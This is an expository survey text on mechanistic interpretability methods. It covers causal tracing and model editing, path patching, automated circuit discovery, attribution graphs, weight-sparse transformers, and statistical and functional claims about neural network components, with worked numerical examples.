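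Tracing and editing results can agree on average even if tracing reveals nothing about individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they traced every layer, made ROME edits at nine layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits worked slightly worse for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

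They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. This is partly because ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which is almost the same setup as tracing itself.

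Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit to another layer can override what the model has stored. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but this is a different question from where an edit will work. They studied short English statements and models of at most 6 billion parameters. They also compared whole layers, so finer locations might still be useful.

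### Later tests of location

Some of the mismatch may come from tracing itself. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. That is only a handful of examples, but a researcher who edits a single layer needs a result that varies less with wording. The mismatch also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Three ways of locating facts agreed in Dream, so a faulty tracing method is unlikely to explain the mismatch there.

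The inference also fails in the other direction, because a successful edit does not show that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined earlier work that had used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and made the model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs. The same edit did much less at 16 random heads. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of these single-head edits matched the effect of fine-tuning output weights across the model.

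Location seems to matter more when the aim is to remove information. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited the components that look up a fact. After these edits, reworded prompts were less likely to bring back the old answer than after edits at locations chosen by methods such as causal tracing, and the models relearned it more slowly or not at all. Hase and colleagues had also tested erasure, but they measured whether the old answer became less probable, which can happen while the model still holds the information.

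In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) knew the true location because they chose it themselves. They taught models personal details of invented people, split the people into groups, and let training on each group change only its own 5% of the weights, picked at random from most of the model. They then applied existing unlearning methods and checked which weights changed. On email addresses in the smaller of their two models, the best existing method scored 0.515 for precision, where 0.5 is chance. A simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915, and its models leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method was equally resistant to this further training. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts to chosen weights, so most models may have no equally precise location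 to find.

The type of intervention also matters. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), restricting changes to the layers that patching had identified improved methods that alter activations but made a method that alters weights considerably worse.

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, traced one such failure to redundancy. They studied mathematical solutions in which a model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign. In all five models they tested in full, most of these errors arose in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting a direction associated with the sign corrected between 4% and 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. It corrected 13 of 14 in one test on Llama-3.3-70B. In Phi-4 the location was equally clear, but the subtraction corrected almost none of the errors because about 15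 layers all push towards the same sign.

Testing a weak intervention may therefore be a better way to choose where to edit than mapping which parts a behaviour depends on. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that a model's response to a weak intervention best predicted whether a stronger one would change the target without damaging other behaviour, while location alone predicted little. Some researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, as in *Moir* (2026). Those who studied LLaDA and Dream instead tried edits at different tokens and ranges of layers, and used the results to choose where to edit.

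## Connectomic claims: how the parts are wired together

A connectomic claim arranges components into a directed graph, whereas a topographic claim only names an unordered set of them. Each edge in the graph runs from a sender to a receiver, and means that the sender's output changes what the receiver does in a way the behaviour depends on. "Head 8.6 passes information to head 9.9" describes one edge.

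To support an edge between two components, *Implementational Mode* requires an experiment that changes the sender's signal only along its route to the receiver. This must have a much larger effect than changing the signal along comparable routes. The effect must also run in only one direction, as it always does in a transformer.

### Layer order and shared activity

The residual stream lets any attention head in GPT-2 Small pass information to any head in a later layer, which makes 9,504 pairs. All of them would count as wired before training began if wiring meant only that one head could pass information to another.

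Training affects whether a later part of the network reads what an earlier part writes to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and each head reads and writes through only 64. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel in which two heads can easily use separate directions and never interact. What a head writes stays in the stream unless a later part deletes it, so another head can read it many layers later.

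In the causal graphs that Mueller and colleagues describe, an edge runs from a cause to its effect, so showing that an edge exists means changing the source and seeing the target change. Shared activity isn't enough. Two heads may both respond to a repeated name because each detects the repetition independently, and altering one would then leave the other unchanged. It also isn't enough that one head attends to a token where another has written, because many components write to the residual stream at that token.

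### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found a clear example of wiring in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. If the text is "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and the model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", it should predict "ley" next.

A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "ley", the vector it adds to the stream records that the previous token was "Durs". In the second layer, an induction head at the final "Durs" compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens. The key at "ley" includes the record of "Durs", so it matches. The induction head attends to "ley" and copies it, which raises the logit of "ley".

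A one-layer model cannot do this, because no earlier head has added information about a token's neighbour to its key. The two-layer models could also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so they weren't relying on word pairs learned in training.

An edge between heads has to specify which of the receiving head's inputs it affects. Here the previous-token head feeds the induction head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. In Q-composition, the earlier head affects the later head's queries, which also changes where the later head attends. In V-composition, it affects the values, which changes what the later head copies. Attention patterns alone would show one head attending to the previous token and another attending to "ley", but not that the second depends on the first.

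### Reading connections from the weights

Elhage and colleagues also estimated connections without running the model on any text. They used two matrices. The earlier head's W_OV turns the stream at the token it attends to into the vector it writes. The later head's W_QK scores how well the stream at one token, acting as a query, matches the stream at another, acting as a key. The score for K-composition is

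‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, W_QK is transposed, and for V-composition, the later head's own W_OV takes its place.

Suppose the stream has only two slots, and the number in the first identifies the token. Let W_OV have rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), so the earlier head triples the number in the previous token's first slot and writes the result into the current token's second slot. Let W_QK have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), so the later head compares the current token's first slot with the second slot of earlier tokens. The product W_QK W_OV has rows (6, 0) and (0, 0). It compares the current token with the token before each earlier one, which is what an induction head needs. The score is 6 / (2 × 3) = 1. If W_QK had rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) instead, the later head would read only the first slot,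 so the product and the score would both be zero.

The score depends on the order in which the matrices are multiplied. In the second case above, swapping the two matrices would change it from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues later found that their software had rearranged the matrices, which is harmless for some calculations but not for this norm. Their original diagram of the two-layer model showed the induction heads depending on a single earlier head, but the corrected diagram showed that two of them also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

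The score works less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. One likely reason is that the score averages over everything a head can read or write. For two heads the size of those in GPT-2 Small that use each of their 64 directions equally, the score is about 0.036 if the directions are random. One perfectly matched direction raises it only to about 0.039, even though that direction may carry the entire message. *Talking Heads* split each matrix into separate directions and scored those, which made the connections much clearer.

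Even a clear score shows only that the later head could read what the earlier head writes. Testing whether the connection matters on real text requires an intervention.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a part's output for every later part at once. For example, suppose a tiny network starts with the number 1 in its stream. Part one adds twice what it reads, which makes 3. Part two adds ten times what it reads, so the output is 33. If a researcher replaces part one's output with its value for an input of 0, part two reads 1 instead of 3 and the output falls to 11. From this drop of 22, the researcher can tell that part one matters, but not how much of its effect reaches the output directly and how much passes through part two.

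Path patching replaces the signal on only one route. If part two receives the replacement while the output still receives part one's normal 2, the result is 1 + 2 + 10 = 13. So 20 of the 22 passes through part two, and the other 2 goes directly to the output.

Wang and colleagues introduced the method for pairs of attention heads. They first ran the model on a normal prompt and an altered one and saved the activations. They then reran the normal prompt with the sender's output from the altered run, held all other heads at their normal outputs, and recorded what the receiver computed. Finally, they ran the normal prompt again, replacing only the receiver's output with the recorded value, and measured the logit difference. Because they let the MLP layers between sender and receiver recalculate, an edge found this way may pass through one.

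Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this from single edges to whole graphs. A hypothesis lists all the routes from input to output that are supposed to matter. The researchers give each route its own copy of the input, then feed the normal text to the listed routes and a different text to the rest. If the list is complete, the model should predict as well as before. They score it by how much its predictions change:

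proportion explained = 1 − (change under the hypothesis / change when no route through the induction heads counts)

A test of the account of induction heads used web text and a two-layer model with eight heads in each layer. The simple version, in which the previous-token head feeds the keys while queries and values come straight from the tokens, explained only 28.2%. Including routes through first-layer heads that attend to the token itself raised this to 48.6%, and letting the heads match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%.

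The researchers then looked at the words the reduced model still predicted badly, and found that one induction head also favoured earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding routes for this brought the total to 73.5%. The edge in the simple account is real, but on ordinary text these heads depend on many other edges. Path patching and the corrected composition scores both found one of these, in which induction heads read from a head that attends to several recent tokens. Because the two results come from different methods and different models, they are good evidence that the connection is common.

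A high score doesn't show that a graph is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical parts. A graph containing just over half of the parts would explain 100% of the behaviour, even though the remaining parts also vote.

### Searching for edges automatically

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, too many to test by hand. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces the signal with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output probabilities shift by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should be above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers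 had found by hand.

ACDC removes edges one at a time, so its result depends on the order. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, ACDC can remove the edge of whichever it tests first without losing the behaviour, but must then keep the edge of the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result in one of their cases, and that the choice of corrupted prompts made a large difference.

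Later methods evaluate all the edges together or reuse training across behaviours. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) trains an on-off switch for every edge at the same time. On a version of the name task, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges to produce an equally faithful circuit. Edge pruning also worked on a 13-billion-parameter model. *MechRL* (2026) trains a search procedure on twelve behaviours and applies it to new ones without starting again.

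However efficient the search, there may be more than one graph to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models for one task, continuing a repeated sequence of unrelated words, and varied only the frequency of the words. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but further tests suggested a shared mechanism. Edges found only for one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with words of similar frequency also gave different edges. The researchers then trained small models to follow two rules that did use different parts, and their tests detected the difference.

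They also found that a common test of these graphs is flawed because it keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one chosen edge. Keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the chosen edges. Such a test can support a topographic claim about the components, but it provides little evidence about the wiring between them.

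Choosing the graph with the best faithfulness score is not enough, because faithfulness can misrank circuits found by automated search, just as Geng and colleagues found it did with edited circuits. When two circuits of equal size came from the same method, the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts in 13% to 24% of cases, depending on the method.

### Attribution graphs

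In a graph of heads and MLP layers, each node is large and does many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for tracing connections between features instead. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP layers' outputs instead of reconstructing their activations. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

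To study one prompt, the researchers add whatever correction makes the replacement match the original's output exactly. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the original model used. Each feature's input is then a simple sum. An edge has the value

a × w

where a is how active the sending feature is and w is the weight connecting it to the receiver. If a is 2 and w is 0.5, the edge adds 1 to the receiver's input. On "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes as "DAG", features for each word feed features for its initial letter, and these feed features that promote "DAG".

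Matching outputs doesn't prove that the two models work the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues also altered features in the original model and measured the effects. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these measurements. The replacement model predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew considerably over further layers.

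Fixing the attention patterns leaves out any edge that works by changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt". That missing connection is what makes a head an induction head. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work by Kamath and colleagues makes progress by tracing attention to pairs of features, but that the resulting graphs are seldom simple because the computation is spread across many heads.

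An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. The weights between features stay the same on every prompt, but many large ones connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect on real text. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. They use shared activity only to discard connections, since it cannot establish them. The filter also hides some connections that matter, because a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time.

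### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided using a replacement model by training transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons and single channels of the residual stream or of an attention head, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuits for twenty simple Python tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

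One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the opening mark, and the second as a value to copy its type. The circuit's main parts have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in such models have an understandable role, but that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

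These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable systems. They also trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This suggests that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in related ways, but doesn't show that their wiring matches.

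These methods all produce graphs of "the model", but their edges mean different things:

| Method | Nodes | What an edge means | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | Attention heads | The later head can pick up what the earlier one writes | The weights, whatever the text |
| Path patching | Any chosen parts | Changing the signal on this route changes the output | The prompts and replacements tested |
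| ACDC | Heads and MLP layers | Removing this connection changed the output too much | The prompts, threshold and search order |
| Attribution graph | Mainly features of a replacement model | One node adds this much to another's input | One prompt, with attention fixed |
| Weight-sparse circuit | Neurons and channels | A nonzero weight joins the two | One task in a specially trained model |

### What a wiring diagram explains

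In 1986, John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. They traced the connections in electron microscope images, which show where neurons meet but not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The signals did not spread as models based on the wiring diagram predicted, partly because some neurons communicate chemically without a direct connection.

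Researchers know the strength and sign of every weight in a language model, which is much more than the worm's map provides. But a full list of weights does not explain how the model works. Similarly, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor whose wiring was fully known, and could not work out how it operated.

A wiring diagram becomes much more informative when researchers also know what the system is for. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of 64 cell types in the fruit fly's visual system, using connections from a map of the fly's brain. They didn't know the properties of the individual cells and synapses, so they estimated them by training the model to detect motion. The activity it predicted agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. They found that this approach is more likely to work when each neuron has few connections,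 which may be encouraging for weight-sparse transformers.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025, using simulated networks, that two networks with identical wiring can perform the same task with different internal activity. Matching recordings of a small subset of neurons was often enough to predict the activity of the rest.

The two-number example shows that knowing two heads are connected isn't enough to know what the connection does. If the 2 in W_QK becomes −2, the composition score is still 1, because the norm ignores signs. Path patching would still show that the connection matters. But the later head would now attend less to the token that followed last time, instead of more.

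## Statistical claims: what the activations look like

A statistical claim describes how often or how strongly parts of a network are active over a stated body of text. For example, head 9.9 and two similar heads give 59% of their attention to the indirect object in the template sentences. A wiring diagram does not include this information, since it shows only which parts can influence each other.

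The usual summaries are how often the component is active, its mean and spread, the shape of its histogram, and the inputs on which it is most active. If the component outputs a vector, researchers can also estimate its effective dimension. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the output along uncorrelated axes:

effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

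If the output of a head in GPT-2 Small varied equally along all 64 dimensions it can write to, the measure would be 64. If it varied along only two, with variances 9 and 1, the measure would be 100 / 82, or about 1.2, so the output would lie close to a line.

*Implementational Mode* requires a statistical claim to have a named body of text, an argument that the text covers the cases the claim is about, and figures that stay stable across samples. Stability depends on how the researcher samples. Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 1,000 tokens, a rate of 5%. If the tokens were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.6% to 6.4%. But if the tokens came from ten documents of equal length, and all 50 activations were in one document, the neuron might never be active in the next ten documents. Repeatedly drawing ten documents from the original ten, with repeats allowed, gives a 95%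 interval from 0% to 15%.

The same page traces this level to neuroscience, particularly to recordings David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published in 1962. They showed cats bars of light and found cells in the visual cortex that fired most when the bar had a particular orientation. A graph of a cell's firing rate against orientation is a tuning curve. It contains more than a histogram because the experimenter chose each orientation. Interpretability researchers usually record activations on text they didn't choose input by input, then look for something in common among the inputs that produce the highest activations.

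### Two peaks and strong activity

Suppose a neuron's activation is near 0 on half of the tokens and near 8 on the other half. The neuron might act as a switch, or it might respond gradually to how much a text resembles code, with two peaks appearing because the researcher sampled only novels and software. To test for a switch, the researcher could set the neuron to 4. If later parts of the network respond as they would to 0 or to 8, a switch is plausible, but a response about halfway between would count against it.

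Strong activity is similarly weak evidence of importance. If one head adds 5 to the logit of "Mary" and a later head always subtracts 5, both are very active but their contributions cancel. A neuron that stays near 100 on every token has a high mean, but it cannot help the network distinguish inputs. A neuron that is almost always inactive may determine the output on the few tokens where it is active, and its mean would not show this.

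### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Labels based on the texts that most activate a component can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested such labels on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. In novels, the top sentences described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

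The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction in activation space, so the high rate for neurons doesn't by itself show that neurons are meaningful. Neurons had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets.

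Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the few sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset are largely unrelated to those in another. Top examples are also a tiny sample, since ten of the 164,246 Quora questions are only 0.006%, and they provide no information about the neuron's moderate activations.

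Some patterns hold more widely. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in 27% of the word-neuron pairs tested, but only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers therefore recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

### Features in untrained networks

Mechanistic Validity argues that checking a label against the examples that suggested it is circular. Automated scoring partly avoids this by also testing the label on text where the feature is inactive. One language model writes the label, and a model then uses it to judge whether the right tokens are marked in a text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

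A good automated interpretability score doesn't show that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions had similar scores. In the smallest models, features from the random versions scored relatively poorly, so the scores can partly distinguish trained from random models at that size.

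Random layers scramble a word's vector in a consistent way, so a sparse autoencoder can still find a feature for the word "tasks". When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving each occurrence of a word a new random vector, scores fell close to chance. "This feature is active on 'tasks'" is therefore a true statistical claim about an untrained network, and it does not show that training created the feature.

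Heap and colleagues did find a statistic that separates trained models from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a single token and 2 bits for four tokens with equal shares. It rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

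*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general test based on the same comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the scan that some passed by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes errors of this kind. It does not help with a random network, which really does carry information about its input. The paper therefore measures a finding against random networks instead of chance:

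p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes on every layer of BERT did better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers.

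What the test can show depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In the paper's test on place names, a Pythia model kept its trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were randomised. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore either preserve geographical information that random layers partly lose or add more, although much of it was already in the word vectors.

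### Dictionaries that barely learn

Researchers can also restrict the sparse autoencoder and leave the network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each feature a random starting direction and limited how far training could move it, keeping its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts through features, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

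The restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful learned direction. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the model studied typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and one design explained 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%. In one test, the fixed directions still predicted a concept such as sentiment from a single feature as well as ordinary ones did. The researchers attribute this to the number of features, since a few out of tens of thousands will match almost any concept by chance.

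Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some used far more often than others. All four sparse autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the directions that generated them.

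### Whether a second run finds the same features

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can produce different features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which the overlap was as low as 30%. The paper's own measure pairs each feature from one run with a feature from the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, ignoring sign. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The best pairing has similarities of 0.8 and 1, so the consistency is 0.9.

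On a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, TopK reached about 0.80. This is probably a favourable figure, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. The average also conceals a large difference between rare and common features:

| Activations per million tokens | Matched features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
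| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Paired features with less similar directions also had less similar labels. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. The average was 1.71 for pairs with the least similar directions and 8.28 for pairs with a direction similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs. A label for a rare feature may therefore describe one training run more than it describes the model, which is a problem for anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

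Features can be right even when their consistency across runs is low. In an artificial test with 80 true features and room for 160, the learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those from another run, because each run could settle on any of several good matches. Song and colleagues point out that high consistency doesn't prove that features are right. For example, two runs on a random network might well agree on the feature for "tasks".

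### Where a statistical claim ends

The shape of a set of activations is a statistical finding until a researcher ties it to a variable. For example, the claim that some activations form a ring is statistical, but it becomes representational when a researcher adds that position on the ring follows the day of the week. By this rule, a list of top examples is statistical, but the label "songs" is not. Hubel and Wiesel's tuning curves would also be representational, even though the framework gives them as the origin of the statistical level.

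Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, work at this boundary by comparing a neuron's whole distribution of activations across labelled topics. Suppose a neuron is always at 5 on sports articles, and at either 1 or 9, equally often, on business articles. It is active on every article and has the same mean for both topics, yet its value always identifies the topic. Their separability score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, as in this example. On news articles, the average score was 0.366 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and 0.709 for the features of a large sparse autoencoder. However, any feature that is active on only one topic automatically scores 1, even if it is active on just one article. This may favour large dictionaries with many rare features.

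### Finding hypotheses and noticing change

Statistical findings are an easy source of hypotheses, because a researcher can record thousands of features in one pass through a text without intervening on any of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its proposed controls. Someone looking for abstract concepts could use entropy to set aside features that respond to a single token before starting on more demanding experiments.

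Statistics can also show that a model has changed, even if nobody understands the component involved or its label is wrong. For example, a feature might be active on 1% of tokens before further training and 4% of the same tokens afterwards. The researcher has to use the same dictionary both times, since a new one might contain different features.

The text has to stay the same too. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on BERT's activations that could usually identify which of the four datasets a sentence came from. Activations can therefore help researchers notice when people begin using a model for something new. But a feature can also become more active in everyday use while the model stays the same, so researchers should run the old model on the new text before attributing the change to training.

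## Functional claims: what a single part does to its input

A functional claim gives a rule that turns a component's input into its output. If x is what the component reads and f is the rule, the claim is that

output ≈ f(x)

over a stated range of inputs. The rule has to be exact enough to predict outputs on text the researcher didn't use to find it. *Implementational Mode* considers "it copies tokens" too vague, since that doesn't settle which tokens the component copies or how far their logits rise. "On web text, the head adds between 2 and 4 to the logit of any name it attends to" could turn out false on the next page, so a researcher can test it.

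### The replacement test

The most direct test is to replace the component with the claimed rule and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If the rule is right, the network should behave much as before. The result needs to be compared with ablating the component, because many components have little effect on the network's behavior. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the component ablated and 3.05 with the rule in its place. The rule then preserves 1 − 0.05 / 0.2, or 75%, of the component's effect. If ablation had also raised the loss only to 3.05, the rule would have preserved none of the effect.

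Explanations that sound reasonable can fail this test. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) approximated one MLP layer of a small Pythia model with 32,768 sparse features. A language model wrote a sentence describing when each feature is active, and a language model then used these sentences to predict the features' activations on new text. Putting these predictions into the network did about as much damage as setting the layer's output to zero, even after the researchers rescaled them to a realistic range.

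The main problem was false positives. Only 32 features are active at a time, so explanations that correctly ruled out 99% of the inactive ones would still wrongly mark more than 300 as active. The actual explanations ruled out about 80%. They were also tested only on the easier task, predicting when each feature is active, because the researchers left what each feature writes unchanged.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

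An attention head's rule also has two halves, where the head attends and what it writes. Suppose a head gives 0.75 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.25 to "John", and adds 4 to a name's logit for each full unit of attention. It adds 3 to "Mary" and 1 to "John", which raises the logit difference by 2. If it subtracted 4 instead, the difference would fall by 2, although its attention pattern would be the same. The difference would also fall by 2 if the head still added 4 but swapped its attention between the names.

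Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, ran the replacement test on the attention half alone. A language model wrote short Python programs that predict a head's attention weights from the text. A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If the real weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the score is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. The best programs averaged 0.69 for GPT-2 Small and 0.79 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

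The researchers then put the programs into the models, starting with the best matches, but kept each head's own writing half. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by as little as 16%. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

Part of this success may come from heads that do very little. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs worked no better than deleting them until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues suspect that these heads mostly attend to a sink, a token (often the first) that absorbs unneeded attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) excluded the sinks in Mistral-7B and sorted the remaining attention by type of operation. For the median head, the most common operation covered less than a quarter of that attention.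 The two studies used different models and sets of operations, but attention to the sink could give a head a high score even if no simple rule describes the rest of its attention.

### Three meanings of "function"

Suppose a neuron is active on computer code. People might say that its function is to detect code, to raise the logit of a closing bracket, or to help the model write programs that run. The first is a statistical claim about when the neuron is active. The second describes what the neuron does to its input, and is the only functional claim in the sense used here. The third describes what the neuron contributes to the whole model.

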